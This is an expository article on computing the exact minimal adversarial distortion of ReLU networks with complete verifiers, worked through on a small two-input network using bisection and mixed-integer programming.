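# Computing the exact minimal adversarial distortion of ReLU networks with complete verifiers

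## The smallest change that flips a classifier's decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into "automobile" and "truck", or scans of handwritten digits into the numbers 0 to 9. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, and a change that a person would hardly notice can often make a neural network put an input in a different class. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) shows a handwritten 1 that its network classifies as a 3 after such a change, and an automobile that it classifies as a truck. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The minimal adversarial distortion of an input, written ε*, is the size of the smallest change that produces one.

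The obvious way to estimate ε* is to attack the network, searching for the smallest change that produces an adversarial example, but a failed attack proves very little. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that defences which looked successful when published were often defeated later by a new class of attacks. Bastani and colleagues retrained a network on adversarial examples from one algorithm and found that it looked more robust when measured with that algorithm, but not with a more accurate one. The true ε* doesn't depend on the choice of attack, and for small networks it can be computed with a proof.

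### A network with two inputs

A ReLU network takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. It computes weighted sums of those numbers, adds a constant to each sum, and passes each result through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t). This leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The results may feed into further layers of weighted sums and ReLUs. At the end, the network produces one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. The weights are already trained and stay fixed from here on.

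A network for digit images has 784 inputs and ten scores. The following one has two inputs, x1 and x2, two ReLUs and two classes, A and B, and it is small enough to solve by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- h2 = ReLU(−1.5·x1 − 0.5)
- score A = 1
- score B = h1 + h2

Both inputs must lie between −2 and 2, and a tie between the scores counts as B. At the starting point, (0, 0), both weighted sums equal −0.5, so both ReLUs output 0. A scores 1 and B scores 0, so the network assigns class A. The goal is to find the smallest distance the point must move for the class to become B.

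### What "smallest" means

Which change is smallest depends on how one measures distance. Suppose x1 changes by d1 and x2 by d2. The L∞ distance is the larger of |d1| and |d2|, the L1 distance is their sum, and the L2 distance is the straight-line length, √(d1² + d2²). All three extend to any number of inputs. The move from (0, 0) to (0.75, 0.75) has length 0.75 in L∞, 1.5 in L1 and 1.061 in L2, whereas the move from (0, 0) to (−1, 0) has length 1 in all three. So the first move is shorter in L∞ but longer in L1 and L2. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* that it is hard to say which distance best captures what people mean by "close". Almost everyone in the field still uses this family of distances.

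With a distance chosen, the definition reads:

ε* = inf { distance from x to x′ : x′ is a valid input and the network gives x′ a different class from x }

Here "inf" stands for infimum, the largest number that no distance in the set falls below. The same quantity has several names in the literature. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, call it the local robustness radius, Bastani and colleagues call it pointwise robustness, and Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, call it the decision boundary distance. Tjeng and colleagues use a slightly different definition. They measure the distance to the nearest input that the network assigns to a class other than the *true* label, so an image that the network already misclassifies has distortion 0. The definition above instead uses the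 class the network assigns to the original input, whether or not it is correct.

Several details in it affect the answer.

Pixel values have a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, so Tjeng and colleagues admit only adversarial examples within the valid range. If the two-input network accepted only numbers between 0 and 1, the point (−1, 0) would be excluded and ε* in L2 would rise from 1 to 1.061. If no valid input belonged to another class, ε* would be infinite by convention.

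The untargeted version of the problem allows any new class, while the targeted version fixes the new class in advance, for instance "make this 1 look like a 3". The untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minimums over all the other classes, so for a digit image one can solve nine targeted problems and keep the smallest answer. As a shortcut, Bastani and colleagues try only the class with the second-highest score at the original image, which is usually a sensible guess but may not be the nearest class. With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted problems are the same.

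**Ties.** On the line x1 + x2 = 1.5, to the upper right of the start, score B is exactly 1 and ties with A. Since a tie counts as B, the point (0.75, 0.75) on that line is an adversarial example, and its L∞ distance of 0.75 from the start is the minimum. If a tie counted as A, (0.75, 0.75) would be classified as A, but every point just beyond it would be classified as B. There would then be no closest adversarial example, because there would always be a closer one, so the definition needs an infimum. The infimum is 0.75 under either rule.

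Papers differ on how to treat ties. Bastani and colleagues give an input a label whenever that label's score is at least as high as every other, so a tied input has both labels. Tjeng and colleagues count an input as adversarial only if another class's score is strictly higher than the true class's. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) defines robustness as the true class's score strictly exceeding all the others, so a tie is enough to block a certificate. The choice changes ε* only if the scores tie somewhere with no clearly misclassified input right beside it. This can happen in ReLU networks because a ReLU outputs 0 for all negative inputs. If score A were 0 instead of 1, both scores would be 0 everywhere around the starting point, and its class would depend only on the tie rule.

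### Solving the small network

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off when its input is negative. (At exactly zero, both cases give the same output, so either label works.) The activation pattern of an input is the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either always copies its input or always outputs 0, so the scores are linear functions of x1 and x2. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that each region is convex, with flat sides and no dents. Finding the nearest class-B point inside one region is then easy, because linear inequalities define both the region and the condition "score B is at least 1".

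Two ReLUs allow four patterns. The last three columns of the table give the distance from (0, 0) to the nearest point of class B with the given pattern.

| Pattern | Where it holds | Score B there | L∞ | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5, x1 ≥ −1/3 | x1 + x2 − 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.061 |
| h1 off, h2 on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5, x1 ≤ −1/3 | −1.5·x1 − 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| both on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0.5, x1 ≤ −1/3 | −0.5·x1 + x2 − 1 | 1.5 | 2.167 | 1.789 |
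| both off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5, x1 ≥ −1/3 | 0 | none | none | none |

With h1 on and h2 off, class B begins where x1 + x2 reaches 1.5. Changing both inputs equally gives (0.75, 0.75), the nearest such point in L∞ and L2. In L1 it ties with other points such as (1.5, 0). With h1 off and h2 on, the decision depends only on x1, which has to fall to −1. Leaving x2 unchanged gives (−1, 0).

With both ReLUs on, class B requires x2 − 0.5·x1 ≥ 2, and the nearest such point in this region is (−1, 1.5), at L∞ distance 1.5. The closest point that satisfies the inequality alone is (−4/3, 4/3), at distance 1.333, but x1 + x2 = 0 there, so h1 is off and the formula for score B no longer applies. With both ReLUs off, score B is 0 and no point is classified as B.

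The smallest entry in each column is ε*. It is 0.75 in L∞, where the closest adversarial example is (0.75, 0.75), and 1 in both L1 and L2, where the closest is (−1, 0). The starting point lies in the both-off region, which contains no adversarial examples. The approximate method that Bastani and colleagues propose searches only the linear region around the original input, so it would find none on this network.

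### Attacks, incomplete verifiers and complete verifiers

Adversarial attacks are usually heuristic searches. Most follow the gradient, the direction in which the rival class's score rises fastest. Any adversarial example an attack finds is real, so its distance from the original input is an upper bound on ε*, but a closer one may exist.

The two-input network shows how a gradient attack can miss the closest adversarial example. Score B is flat at (0, 0), so the attack has no gradient to follow and must begin with a step in some direction. If it steps to (0.5, 0.5) and tries to minimise the L2 distance, score B then rises fastest along the diagonal, and the search stops at (0.75, 0.75), at distance 1.061. This point is a local minimum because every other class-B point nearby is farther from the start. The closer point (−1, 0), at distance 1, lies on the opposite side, with class-A territory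 in between. Carlini and colleagues also attribute it to local minima when gradient attacks on a real digit classifier miss the closest example.

An incomplete verifier instead gives a lower bound on ε*. It replaces the network with a relaxation, a version that is easier to analyze and whose possible outputs include everything the real network can produce. If no output of the relaxation flips the class within some radius, then no input within that radius does, so ε* is at least that radius. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), the method of this kind that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which tracks only the lowest and highest value each quantity could take.

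For the two-input network with an L∞ radius ε, the method gives upper bounds of 2ε − 0.5 on the input to h1 and 1.5ε − 0.5 on the input to h2. When both bounds are positive, score B is at most their sum, 3.5ε − 1, which stays below 1 as long as ε is below 4/7, or about 0.571. The method therefore certifies every radius below 4/7 but cannot certify larger ones, although the true ε* is 0.75. The bound is loose because h1 is largest when x1 = +ε and h2 is largest when x1 = −ε, so no single input attains both maxima. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) measures this looseness as the ratio of the true distortion to the certified radius, which here is about 1.31.

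A complete verifier closes the gap, given enough time. It usually answers a decision query, namely whether an adversarial example exists within radius ε. It returns SAT and an example if one exists, or UNSAT if it has proved that none does. For the two-input network in L∞, a query at radius 0.7 gives UNSAT. A query at 0.9 gives SAT, perhaps with the point (0.8, 0.8), since the verifier may return any adversarial example within the radius, not necessarily the closest. Elsaleh and colleagues state in their definition that an UNSAT result gives a certified lower bound on ε* and a SAT result gives an upper bound. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) uses "complete verifier" more narrowly, for an algorithm that computes the distance itself.

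Most current verifiers would use branch and bound to prove UNSAT at radius 0.7, where the interval method is inconclusive. They split the problem into cases and discard a case as soon as a quickly computed bound rules it out. The cases come from the unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be either positive or negative within the radius. A stable ReLU stays on or stays off throughout, so it needs no split. At radius 0.7 both ReLUs are unstable, and we split h2 first.

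1. If h2 is off, score B equals h1, which is at most 2 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.9. That is below 1, so this case contains no adversarial example.
2. If h2 is on, x1 is at most −1/3. The input to h1 is then at most −1/3 + 0.7 − 0.5, a negative number, so h1 must be off. Score B equals h2, which is at most 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.55, again below 1.

Both cases fail, and the proof is complete after one split.

In practice, complete verifiers often run out of time. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on an annual contest that awards verifiers 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gives none for a timeout or "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong result. If two tools disagree, the organisers check the alleged counterexample by running it through the network. An UNSAT claim is harder to check, and some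 tools report one without a proof. One entrant, SobolBox, samples the input region and reports "unsat" with high confidence, a method its developer describes as unsound. Such a result gives no lower bound on ε*. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit, a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one and settles only a fraction of its queries, though users can settle more by letting it run longer.

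### Why listing the patterns fails for real networks

The table above worked because it had only four rows. A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2^n activation patterns, and some networks reach that limit. Hanin and Rolnick cite a classical result on how hyperplanes divide space, which implies that a network with one hidden layer, and no more ReLUs than inputs, has all 2^n patterns unless its weights are aligned in some special way. For 100 ReLUs reading a 784-pixel image, that is about 1.3 × 10^30 patterns. A computer that checked a billion patterns per second would take about forty trillion years to check them all.

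Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that the average number of regions in a randomly initialised network grows roughly like the number of ReLUs raised to the power of the number of inputs, whatever the depth. Their counts on two-dimensional slices through the input space of digit classifiers agree. The result is encouraging for networks with few inputs, but when a network has more inputs than ReLUs, their bound is again 2^n, where n is the number of ReLUs. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, call enumeration prohibitive and estimate the number of regions by sampling instead.

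The search is easier because most of those regions are far from the input. Only unstable ReLUs add patterns within a given radius, and Tjeng and colleagues find that a large share of the ReLUs in their image classifiers are stable. In the two-input network, both ReLUs are stably off up to an L∞ radius of 0.25, and only h1 is unstable between 0.25 and 1/3. With k unstable ReLUs there are at most 2^k patterns, and some of these may not occur. At radius 0.75 both ReLUs are unstable, yet they are never both on, because that would need x2 to be at least 0.833. Still, k grows with the radius and the size of the network, and deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given radius is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. A usable verifier has to rule out most of the patterns in bulk, without checking each one.

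## Bisecting over the radius with yes-or-no queries

A complete verifier answers a yes-or-no query about one radius at a time, so computing ε* means finding the radius at which the answer changes from UNSAT to SAT. Bisection queries the midpoint between a radius known to be safe and a radius known to contain an adversarial example. The answer rules out half of the interval, and the search repeats on the other half until its two ends are nearly equal.

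Carlini and colleagues trace the method to *Reluplex* (2017), in which Guy Katz and colleagues presented a verifier of the same name. Reluplex is an SMT solver designed to handle ReLUs. An SMT solver decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the neural networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For a robustness query, the user writes the network and the limit on distance as linear equations and ReLU constraints. The search needs only the SAT or UNSAT answer and the adversarial example returned with SAT, so any complete verifier can replace Reluplex.

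### The algorithm

The search keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U on ε*. L starts at 0, which is safe because the only input at distance 0 is the original. U starts at the distance of some adversarial example, usually one that an attack found. The user chooses a precision δ, such as 0.001.

1. If U − L is at most δ, stop. Return L, U and the adversarial example at distance U.
2. Otherwise, query the verifier at the midpoint r = (L + U)/2.
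3. If the answer is UNSAT, raise L to r.
4. If the answer is SAT, lower U to the distance of the example that the verifier returned, and keep that example.
5. Go back to step 1.

For the two-input network in L∞, suppose an attack has found the point (0.9, 0.7). Its coordinates sum to 1.6, so score B is 1.1 and the network assigns class B. The search starts with L = 0 and U = 0.9. The table assumes the worst case, in which the verifier's examples always lie at exactly the queried radius r, so U never drops below r.

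| Query | Radius | Answer | L | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | UNSAT | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.675 | UNSAT | 0.675 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.7875 | SAT | 0.675 | 0.7875 |
| 4 | 0.73125 | UNSAT | 0.73125 | 0.7875 |
| 5 | 0.759375 | SAT | 0.73125 | 0.759375 |

At each of these radii, the maximum of score B is 2r − 0.5, at the corner (r, r). It reaches 1 at r = 0.75, so the answers change there. Five more queries, at about 0.7453, 0.7523, 0.7488, 0.7506 and 0.7497, leave L at 0.7497 and U at 0.7506, an interval 0.0009 wide that contains the true value, 0.75. Someone who needs a guaranteed safe radius can use L, and someone who wants the closest adversarial example can use the one found at U.

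### Why it works, and how many queries it needs

The ball of radius r is the set of valid inputs within distance r of the original input. Larger balls contain smaller ones, so an adversarial example in one ball is also in every larger ball. A query that returns SAT at one radius must therefore return SAT at every larger radius, and one that returns UNSAT must return UNSAT at every smaller radius. As the radius grows, the answer changes from UNSAT to SAT at most once, at ε*.

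Both updates keep ε* between L and U, since UNSAT gives a lower bound on ε* and SAT gives an upper bound. At r = ε*, the answer depends on whether a closest adversarial example exists, which can depend on how the network breaks ties, but either update is correct. The argument doesn't depend on the choice of distance or the network's internals.

Every SAT or UNSAT answer at least halves the interval. An interval of starting width W therefore has width at most W/2^k after k answers, and narrowing it to δ takes at most log2(W/δ) queries, rounded up. For the run above, log2(0.9/0.001) is about 9.8, which gives ten queries. Each further decimal digit of precision adds 3.3 queries on average.

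The number of queries is a poor guide to the running time, though, because some queries are harder than others. Eight of the ten radii in the run above are within 0.04 of ε*. Just below ε*, a proof of UNSAT has little slack, and just above it, adversarial examples occupy only a small part of the ball. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) use this kind of bisection to generate difficult test problems for their solver.

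### Choosing where to start

The search needs fewer queries when the starting example is closer to the original input. Carlini and colleagues start from the output of Carlini and Wagner's 2017 attack, a strong gradient attack, because each call to Reluplex is slow. On their undefended digit classifier, that attack's examples lay at an average distance of 0.063 in L∞ and 7.551 in L1. Searching intervals of those widths to a precision of 0.001 takes six queries for L∞ and thirteen for L1, which is partly why their L1 searches ran longer.

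A better starting bound saves few queries, because halving the initial interval saves only one. In the two-input network, the interval method from the previous section certifies every radius below 4/7. Starting from L = 0.571 instead of 0 cuts the number of queries from ten to nine.

Suppose the attack on this network had found the closest adversarial example, (0.75, 0.75), straight away. Bisection from [0, 0.75] would still take ten queries, all UNSAT, because it halves the interval regardless of how close the upper bound is to the true minimum. A single query at 0.749 would be enough, since UNSAT there leaves an interval only 0.001 wide. In practice this is risky, because a verifier that runs out of time at 0.749 has proved nothing, whereas the midpoint queries would have established at least some safe radius.

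**Using the returned example.** Step 4 lowers U to the distance of the returned example rather than to the queried radius. Elsaleh and colleagues do the same in their 2026 implementation. Suppose the query at 0.7875 returns (0.76, 0.75), whose distance is 0.76. U then drops to 0.76, and the next query is at 0.7175 instead of 0.73125. This tighter bound requires no extra queries, and it is valid because the example is adversarial whatever radius was queried.

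U can often be lowered further without the verifier by moving the adversarial example in a straight line towards the original input for as long as the network's prediction still differs from the original class. The attack's point (0.9, 0.7) can move to about (0.844, 0.656), where the coordinates sum to 1.5. This lowers U from 0.9 to 0.844. Each step only requires running the network on one input.

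If no attack has found an adversarial example, one can begin with a small radius and double it until the verifier returns SAT. The last UNSAT radius becomes L, the SAT answer gives U, and bisection proceeds from there. For the two-input network, the queries at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 return UNSAT and the query at 0.8 returns SAT. Bisecting the interval [0.4, 0.8] takes nine more queries, for a total of thirteen.

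Kim and Luedtke use doubling on binarised networks, whose weights are −1, 0 or 1 and whose units output one of two values. They start at an L1 radius of 1 and allow six queries per image. If the solver proves radii 1, 2 and 4 safe but not 8, two queries remain for bisection, which leaves an interval of width 1.

Doubling needs a stopping point in case no adversarial example exists. Valid inputs have a limited range, so some radius covers all of them. In the two-input network, where both inputs lie between −2 and 2, that radius is 2 in L∞. UNSAT at 2 would mean that the network assigns class A to every valid input, so ε* would be infinite.

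### What a timeout does to the search

A verifier with a time limit can also return "unknown", which gives no information about ε*, so the safe response is to leave both L and U unchanged. The search can still end with a correct but wider interval. If the query at 0.73125 in the run above had timed out and the search had stopped there, the result would have been [0.675, 0.7875], which contains 0.75.

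When Reluplex timed out, as it did in 52 of the 90 L∞ searches on the undefended network, Carlini and colleagues reported the last value of U, which is a valid upper bound on ε* but may not be close to it.

Counting a timeout as SAT lets the bisection continue, but U may then no longer be an upper bound on ε*. Suppose ε* is 0.75 and the verifier times out at every radius between 0.7 and 0.78. The search would lower U to 0.73125, then to 0.703125, and would eventually settle on an interval around 0.7. L would still be a correct lower bound, since it increases only when the verifier proves a radius safe, but U would be below ε*. Kim and Luedtke lower their upper end whenever the solver fails to prove a radius safe within one hour. This suits their purpose of comparing how large a radius each solving method can certify, but it doesn't give a valid upper bound on ε*.

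Elsaleh and colleagues instead leave the interval alone after a timeout and try a different radius. Their rule keeps a step ratio, which starts at 1/2, and a direction, which starts as "down". When the direction is down, the next query is at U − ratio × (U − L). When it is up, the next query is at L + ratio × (U − L). With a ratio of 1/2, both formulas give the midpoint. The three possible answers have these effects:

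- **SAT or UNSAT:** update U or L as usual, and reset the ratio to 1/2 and the direction to down.
- **Timeout while the direction is down:** halve the ratio and switch the direction to up.
- **Timeout while the direction is up:** keep the ratio and switch the direction to down.

If queries keep timing out, the search tries the midpoint, then a quarter of the way up from L, a quarter of the way down from U, an eighth of the way up from L, and so on. The queries move towards the ends of the interval because the verifier is more likely to succeed there. A radius just above L adds only a thin shell to a ball already proved safe, and a radius just below U leaves more room for adversarial examples than one near ε*.

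On the two-input network, with the same imagined timeouts between 0.7 and 0.78, the search reaches the interval [0.675, 0.7875] and then queries 0.73125, 0.703125 and 0.759375. All three time out. The next query, at about 0.689, returns UNSAT, so L rises to that value. The search then returns to the midpoint of the new interval, about 0.738, which also times out. Given enough time, the interval approaches [0.7, 0.78], the best this verifier can do, but each improvement takes several timeouts. The search ends when the interval is narrow enough or the overall time budget runs out.

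The order of queries can also affect how much computation they take. In the method of Elsaleh and colleagues, a query at a smaller radius can reuse facts that the verifier derived at a larger one.

### One search or nine

For a digit image, each of the nine targeted problems can have its own bisection. Carlini and colleagues run all nine for ten images, for a total of 90 searches per network and distance metric. At ten queries per search, one image takes about 90 queries.

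Most of this work is unnecessary if only the untargeted ε* is needed. After a full search for one class gives an upper bound U, each remaining class starts with a single query at U − δ. If the answer is UNSAT, that class can't improve the result by more than δ and is eliminated. If the answer is SAT, the class has a closer example, so the search continues bisecting to find its minimum and uses the new, smaller U for later classes. With the classes in random order, the minimum improves an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9 ≈ 2.8 times, counting the first class. The image then needs about three full searches and six single queries.

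Alternatively, a single search can check at each radius whether any input in the ball is assigned a different class. This takes only about ten queries, but each is harder because proving UNSAT means ruling out all nine other classes. The gain depends on how much of the proof is common to several classes.

Kim and Luedtke compared two ways of running a single decision query on their binarised digit classifiers. One solves nine integer programs, one for each other class, with a limit of 400 seconds each. The other solves one integer program with a limit of 3,600 seconds, using extra yes-or-no variables to select the new class. The single program was 3.3 to 6.5 times faster, depending on the network. It also certified larger L1 radii within the time limit, averaging 2.17 on the largest network against 0.64 for the nine programs, though the two versions tied on the smallest network. These networks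 don't use ReLUs, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to networks that do.

Running a separate search for each class also shows how far the input is from each one, which some applications need. For example, a counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to an input that would lead to a desired prediction, and Kim and Luedtke point out that bisection with a fixed target class can find it approximately.

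### The same loop around an incomplete verifier

Bisection can also use an incomplete verifier. The lower end of the interval, L, is still a proved safe radius, but the upper end is only a radius at which the verifier failed to find a proof.

On the two-input network, bisection with the interval method certifies 0.45, fails at 0.675, certifies 0.5625 and fails at 0.61875. After ten queries from [0, 0.9], the search interval is about [0.5713, 0.5722]. It is as narrow as the complete verifier's but doesn't contain ε* = 0.75, because the search converges to 4/7, the largest radius the interval method can certify.

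Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, run this kind of search on transformers that classify the sentiment of film and business reviews. The perturbation changes the vector that represents one word. The search starts at radius 0.01, doubles it until the verifier fails, bisects a fixed number of times and returns only the lower end. They use the result to measure the verifier's precision, since a more precise verifier certifies a larger radius on the same model and sentence. On their six-layer models, their most precise method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as an earlier method did, but took about 85 times as much computing time. Since ε* was the same for both methods, at least the smaller of the two radii was far below it.

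If an attack answers the queries, only the upper end of the interval is reliable. The true answer changes only once as the radius grows, but an attack may succeed at one radius and fail at a larger one. The bisection may therefore stop well above the smallest radius at which the attack could have succeeded.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) uses both substitutes. It gets an upper bound on ε* by searching with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps while staying inside the ball, and a lower bound by searching with linear-programming relaxations. The attack's search stops when the radius changes by less than 0.00001, but that tolerance only describes how precisely the search locates the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. The gap between the two bounds can be much larger, and more queries won't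 reduce it. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact distances for small digit classifiers and found that the best lower bounds from incomplete verifiers fell significantly short of them, especially for deeper networks.

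## Minimising the distance in a mixed-integer program

Successive queries in a bisection cover overlapping balls, so a verifier that starts afresh each time repeats much of its work. Solving a mixed-integer program gives ε* directly. Such a program minimises a quantity subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers, and general-purpose solvers can handle it. Several complete verifiers already write their decision queries in this form, with the limit on distance as one of the constraints. Strong, Wu and colleagues (2020) show in *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* that it is enough to remove that constraint and make the distance the objective. One run then returns both ε* and a closest adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, MIPVerify, works this way.

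### The whole program

Let x be the original input and c the class that the network assigns to it. The program searches for a new input x′ and has this form:

minimise the distance from x to x′, subject to

- x′ is a valid input, for example with every pixel between 0 and 1
- the network's equations hold, from x′ through every layer to the scores
- some other class scores at least as high as c

The last condition uses "at least" because these solvers don't accept strict inequalities. A tie therefore counts as a change of class, as it does in the two-input network.

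For the L∞ distance, the program needs one extra variable, d. It requires every input to change by at most d in either direction and then minimises d, so at the optimum d equals the largest change. L1 can also be written with linear constraints, while L2 makes the objective quadratic and the program an MIQP. For the two-input network, which starts at (0, 0), the L∞ program is:

minimise d, subject to

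- −d ≤ x1 ≤ d and −d ≤ x2 ≤ d
- −2 ≤ x1 ≤ 2 and −2 ≤ x2 ≤ 2
- t1 = x1 + x2 − 0.5 and t2 = −1.5·x1 − 0.5
- h1 = ReLU(t1) and h2 = ReLU(t2)
- h1 + h2 ≥ 1

The weights are constants, so every line except the fourth is linear. In larger networks, convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are also linear, as is batch normalisation after training. Only the ReLUs, and any layers that take a maximum, need special treatment.

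### Encoding one ReLU

Suppose that the input t of a ReLU always lies between two known numbers, l and u, with l negative and u positive. Let h be the ReLU's output, and let a be a variable that can only be 0 (off) or 1 (on). Four inequalities then say exactly that h = ReLU(t):

1. h ≥ 0
2. h ≥ t
3. h ≤ u·a
4. h ≤ t − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, inequality 3 becomes h ≤ 0, which together with inequality 1 forces h = 0. Inequality 2 then requires t ≤ 0, the condition for the ReLU to be off. Inequality 4 becomes 0 ≤ t − l, which is always true because t is never below l.

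If a = 1, inequality 4 becomes h ≤ t, which together with inequality 2 gives h = t. Inequality 1 then requires t ≥ 0, so the ReLU is on. Inequality 3 becomes t ≤ u, which is always true. At t = 0, both values of a give h = 0.

A stable ReLU needs no binary variable. If u ≤ 0, the program sets h = 0, and if l ≥ 0, it sets h = t. The program therefore has one binary variable for each unstable ReLU, rather than one for every ReLU in the network.

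The bounds have to hold for every input that the program allows. Suppose someone set l = −1 for h1 in the two-input network, where t1 can fall to −4.5. Inequality 4 would then require t1 ≥ −1 when a = 0, and the program already requires t1 ≥ 0 when a = 1. The program would therefore exclude every input with t1 below −1, including (−1, 0), the closest adversarial example in L1. It would report an L1 distance of 1.5 instead of 1, and its output would not show the error.

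### Encoding "some other class wins"

In the targeted version, the misclassification condition is one linear inequality: the target's score must be at least the score of c. The untargeted version needs the highest score among all the rivals, and a maximum isn't linear. Tjeng and colleagues encode it much as they encode a ReLU. Each rival i has a score s_i between known bounds l_i and u_i, and a variable a_i that is 1 if the program selects that rival and 0 otherwise. Exactly one a_i must equal 1. A further variable, y, stands for the highest rival score, and for each rival the program requires:

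- y ≥ s_i
- y ≤ s_i + (1 − a_i)·(U_i − l_i), where U_i is the largest upper bound among the rivals other than i

For the selected rival, the two lines force y = s_i. Since y is also at least every other rival's score, the selected rival must have the highest score. For any other rival, the second line has no effect. Its right-hand side is at least U_i because s_i is at least l_i, and y can't exceed U_i because it equals the selected rival's score. The program then requires y to be at least the score of c.

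Tight bounds on the class scores can rule out some classes before the search begins. If the score for "7" always lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "8" between −1 and 0.5, "8" can never have the highest score, so the program needs no variable for it. On one digit classifier, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 0.1, MIPVerify eliminated an average of 6.6 classes per image this way.

### How branch and bound finds the minimum

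Trying every setting of the binary variables a would mean going through every activation pattern, so the solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This turns the program into a linear program, which is quick to solve. Every solution of the original program still satisfies the relaxed constraints, so the relaxed minimum can't be larger than ε*.

When a can be a fraction, inequalities 3 and 4 no longer pin h to the ReLU's output. They only keep it below the straight line that runs from 0 at t = l up to u at t = u:

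h ≤ u·(t − l)/(u − l)

Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t, this line confines the point (t, h) to a triangle.

For the two-input network, suppose that somebody already knows the adversarial example (0.8, 0.8). Its distance, 0.8, is the first incumbent, and the solver can ignore any input farther away than that. Within that box, t1 lies between −2.1 and 1.1, and t2 between −1.7 and 0.7. The upper lines are h1 ≤ 0.55 + 0.344·(x1 + x2) and h2 ≤ 0.35 − 0.4375·x1. Branch and bound then takes five linear programs:

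1. **Both ReLUs relaxed.** The minimum is d = 0.229, at (−0.229, 0.229), with h1 = 0.55 and h2 = 0.45. In the real network both ReLUs output 0 at that point, so it isn't an adversarial example, but it proves that ε* is at least 0.229. The variable a1 equals 0.5 here, as far from a whole number as it can be, so the solver splits on h1.
2. **h1 off.** Score B equals h2, which is at most 0.7 in this box. No input reaches 1, so the solver discards the case.
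3. **h1 on, h2 relaxed.** The minimum rises to 0.736, at (0.736, 0.736). The relaxed h2 is 0.028 there when it should be 0, so the solver splits on h2.
4. **h1 on, h2 off.** The minimum is 0.75, at (0.75, 0.75). This solution satisfies the real network, so it replaces the incumbent.
5. **Both on.** Class B requires x2 − 0.5·x1 ≥ 2, which no point in the box satisfies.

No cases remain, so ε* = 0.75. Solvers call each linear program a node, and the nodes form a search tree. The size of the tree depends on the order of the splits. Splitting on h2 first would give lower bounds of 0.633 and 0.655 for the two halves. Both halves would then need another split, and the tree would have seven nodes.

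The solver discards a case if the relaxed program has no solution, if its minimum is no better than the incumbent, or if its solution already satisfies the real network and is therefore the best in that case. The search must end because the relaxation is exact once every a is fixed. Each fully fixed case is one row of the table of activation patterns in the first section, and branch and bound visited only two of the four rows here.

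According to Strong and colleagues, the main difference is that a decision query stops at the first adversarial example, whereas a minimisation keeps the example as its incumbent and uses it to discard other cases.

A solver stopped early still gives an interval for ε*. The upper end is the incumbent, and the lower end is the smallest relaxation bound among the cases that remain open (or the incumbent, if that is smaller). After the first node above, the interval is [0.229, 0.8]. After the third it is [0.736, 0.8], because only the "h1 on" case is still open. A decision query at 0.76 that timed out would have added no information. The upper end requires a known adversarial example, so it makes sense to run an attack before starting the solver.

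How quickly the lower end rises depends on how tight the relaxation is. Strong and colleagues also converted Marabou, a verifier that implements the Reluplex algorithm, into a minimiser called MarabouOpt. It relaxes each undecided ReLU to h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t, with fixed limits on the range of h, and omits the slanted upper line. On the two-input network with the same box, this relaxation gives 0 at the root and 0.4 in the "h1 on" case, compared with 0.229 and 0.736 above. However, its linear programs have fewer constraints, and in Strong and colleagues' experiments MarabouOpt and MIPVerify did well on different problems.

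### The radius that the bounds need

The upper line of the triangle depends on l and u, and wide bounds raise it. A decision query fixes the radius. If it allows changes of at most 0.1 per pixel, the verifier can calculate l and u for inputs in that small box, and many ReLUs are stable there. A minimisation has no fixed radius from which to calculate these bounds, because the radius is the unknown.

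The safe choice is to calculate l and u over all valid inputs. In the two-input network, x1 and x2 can each lie anywhere between −2 and 2, so t1 ranges from −4.5 to 3.5 and t2 from −3.5 to 2.5. The upper line then allows h1 to be 1.75 at the starting point, where its true value is 0. The relaxed score B can reach 1 without any change to the input, so the root bound is 0. The "h1 off" case also has a bound of 0, so the solver must split it as well, and the tree grows to seven nodes, the most possible with two ReLUs.

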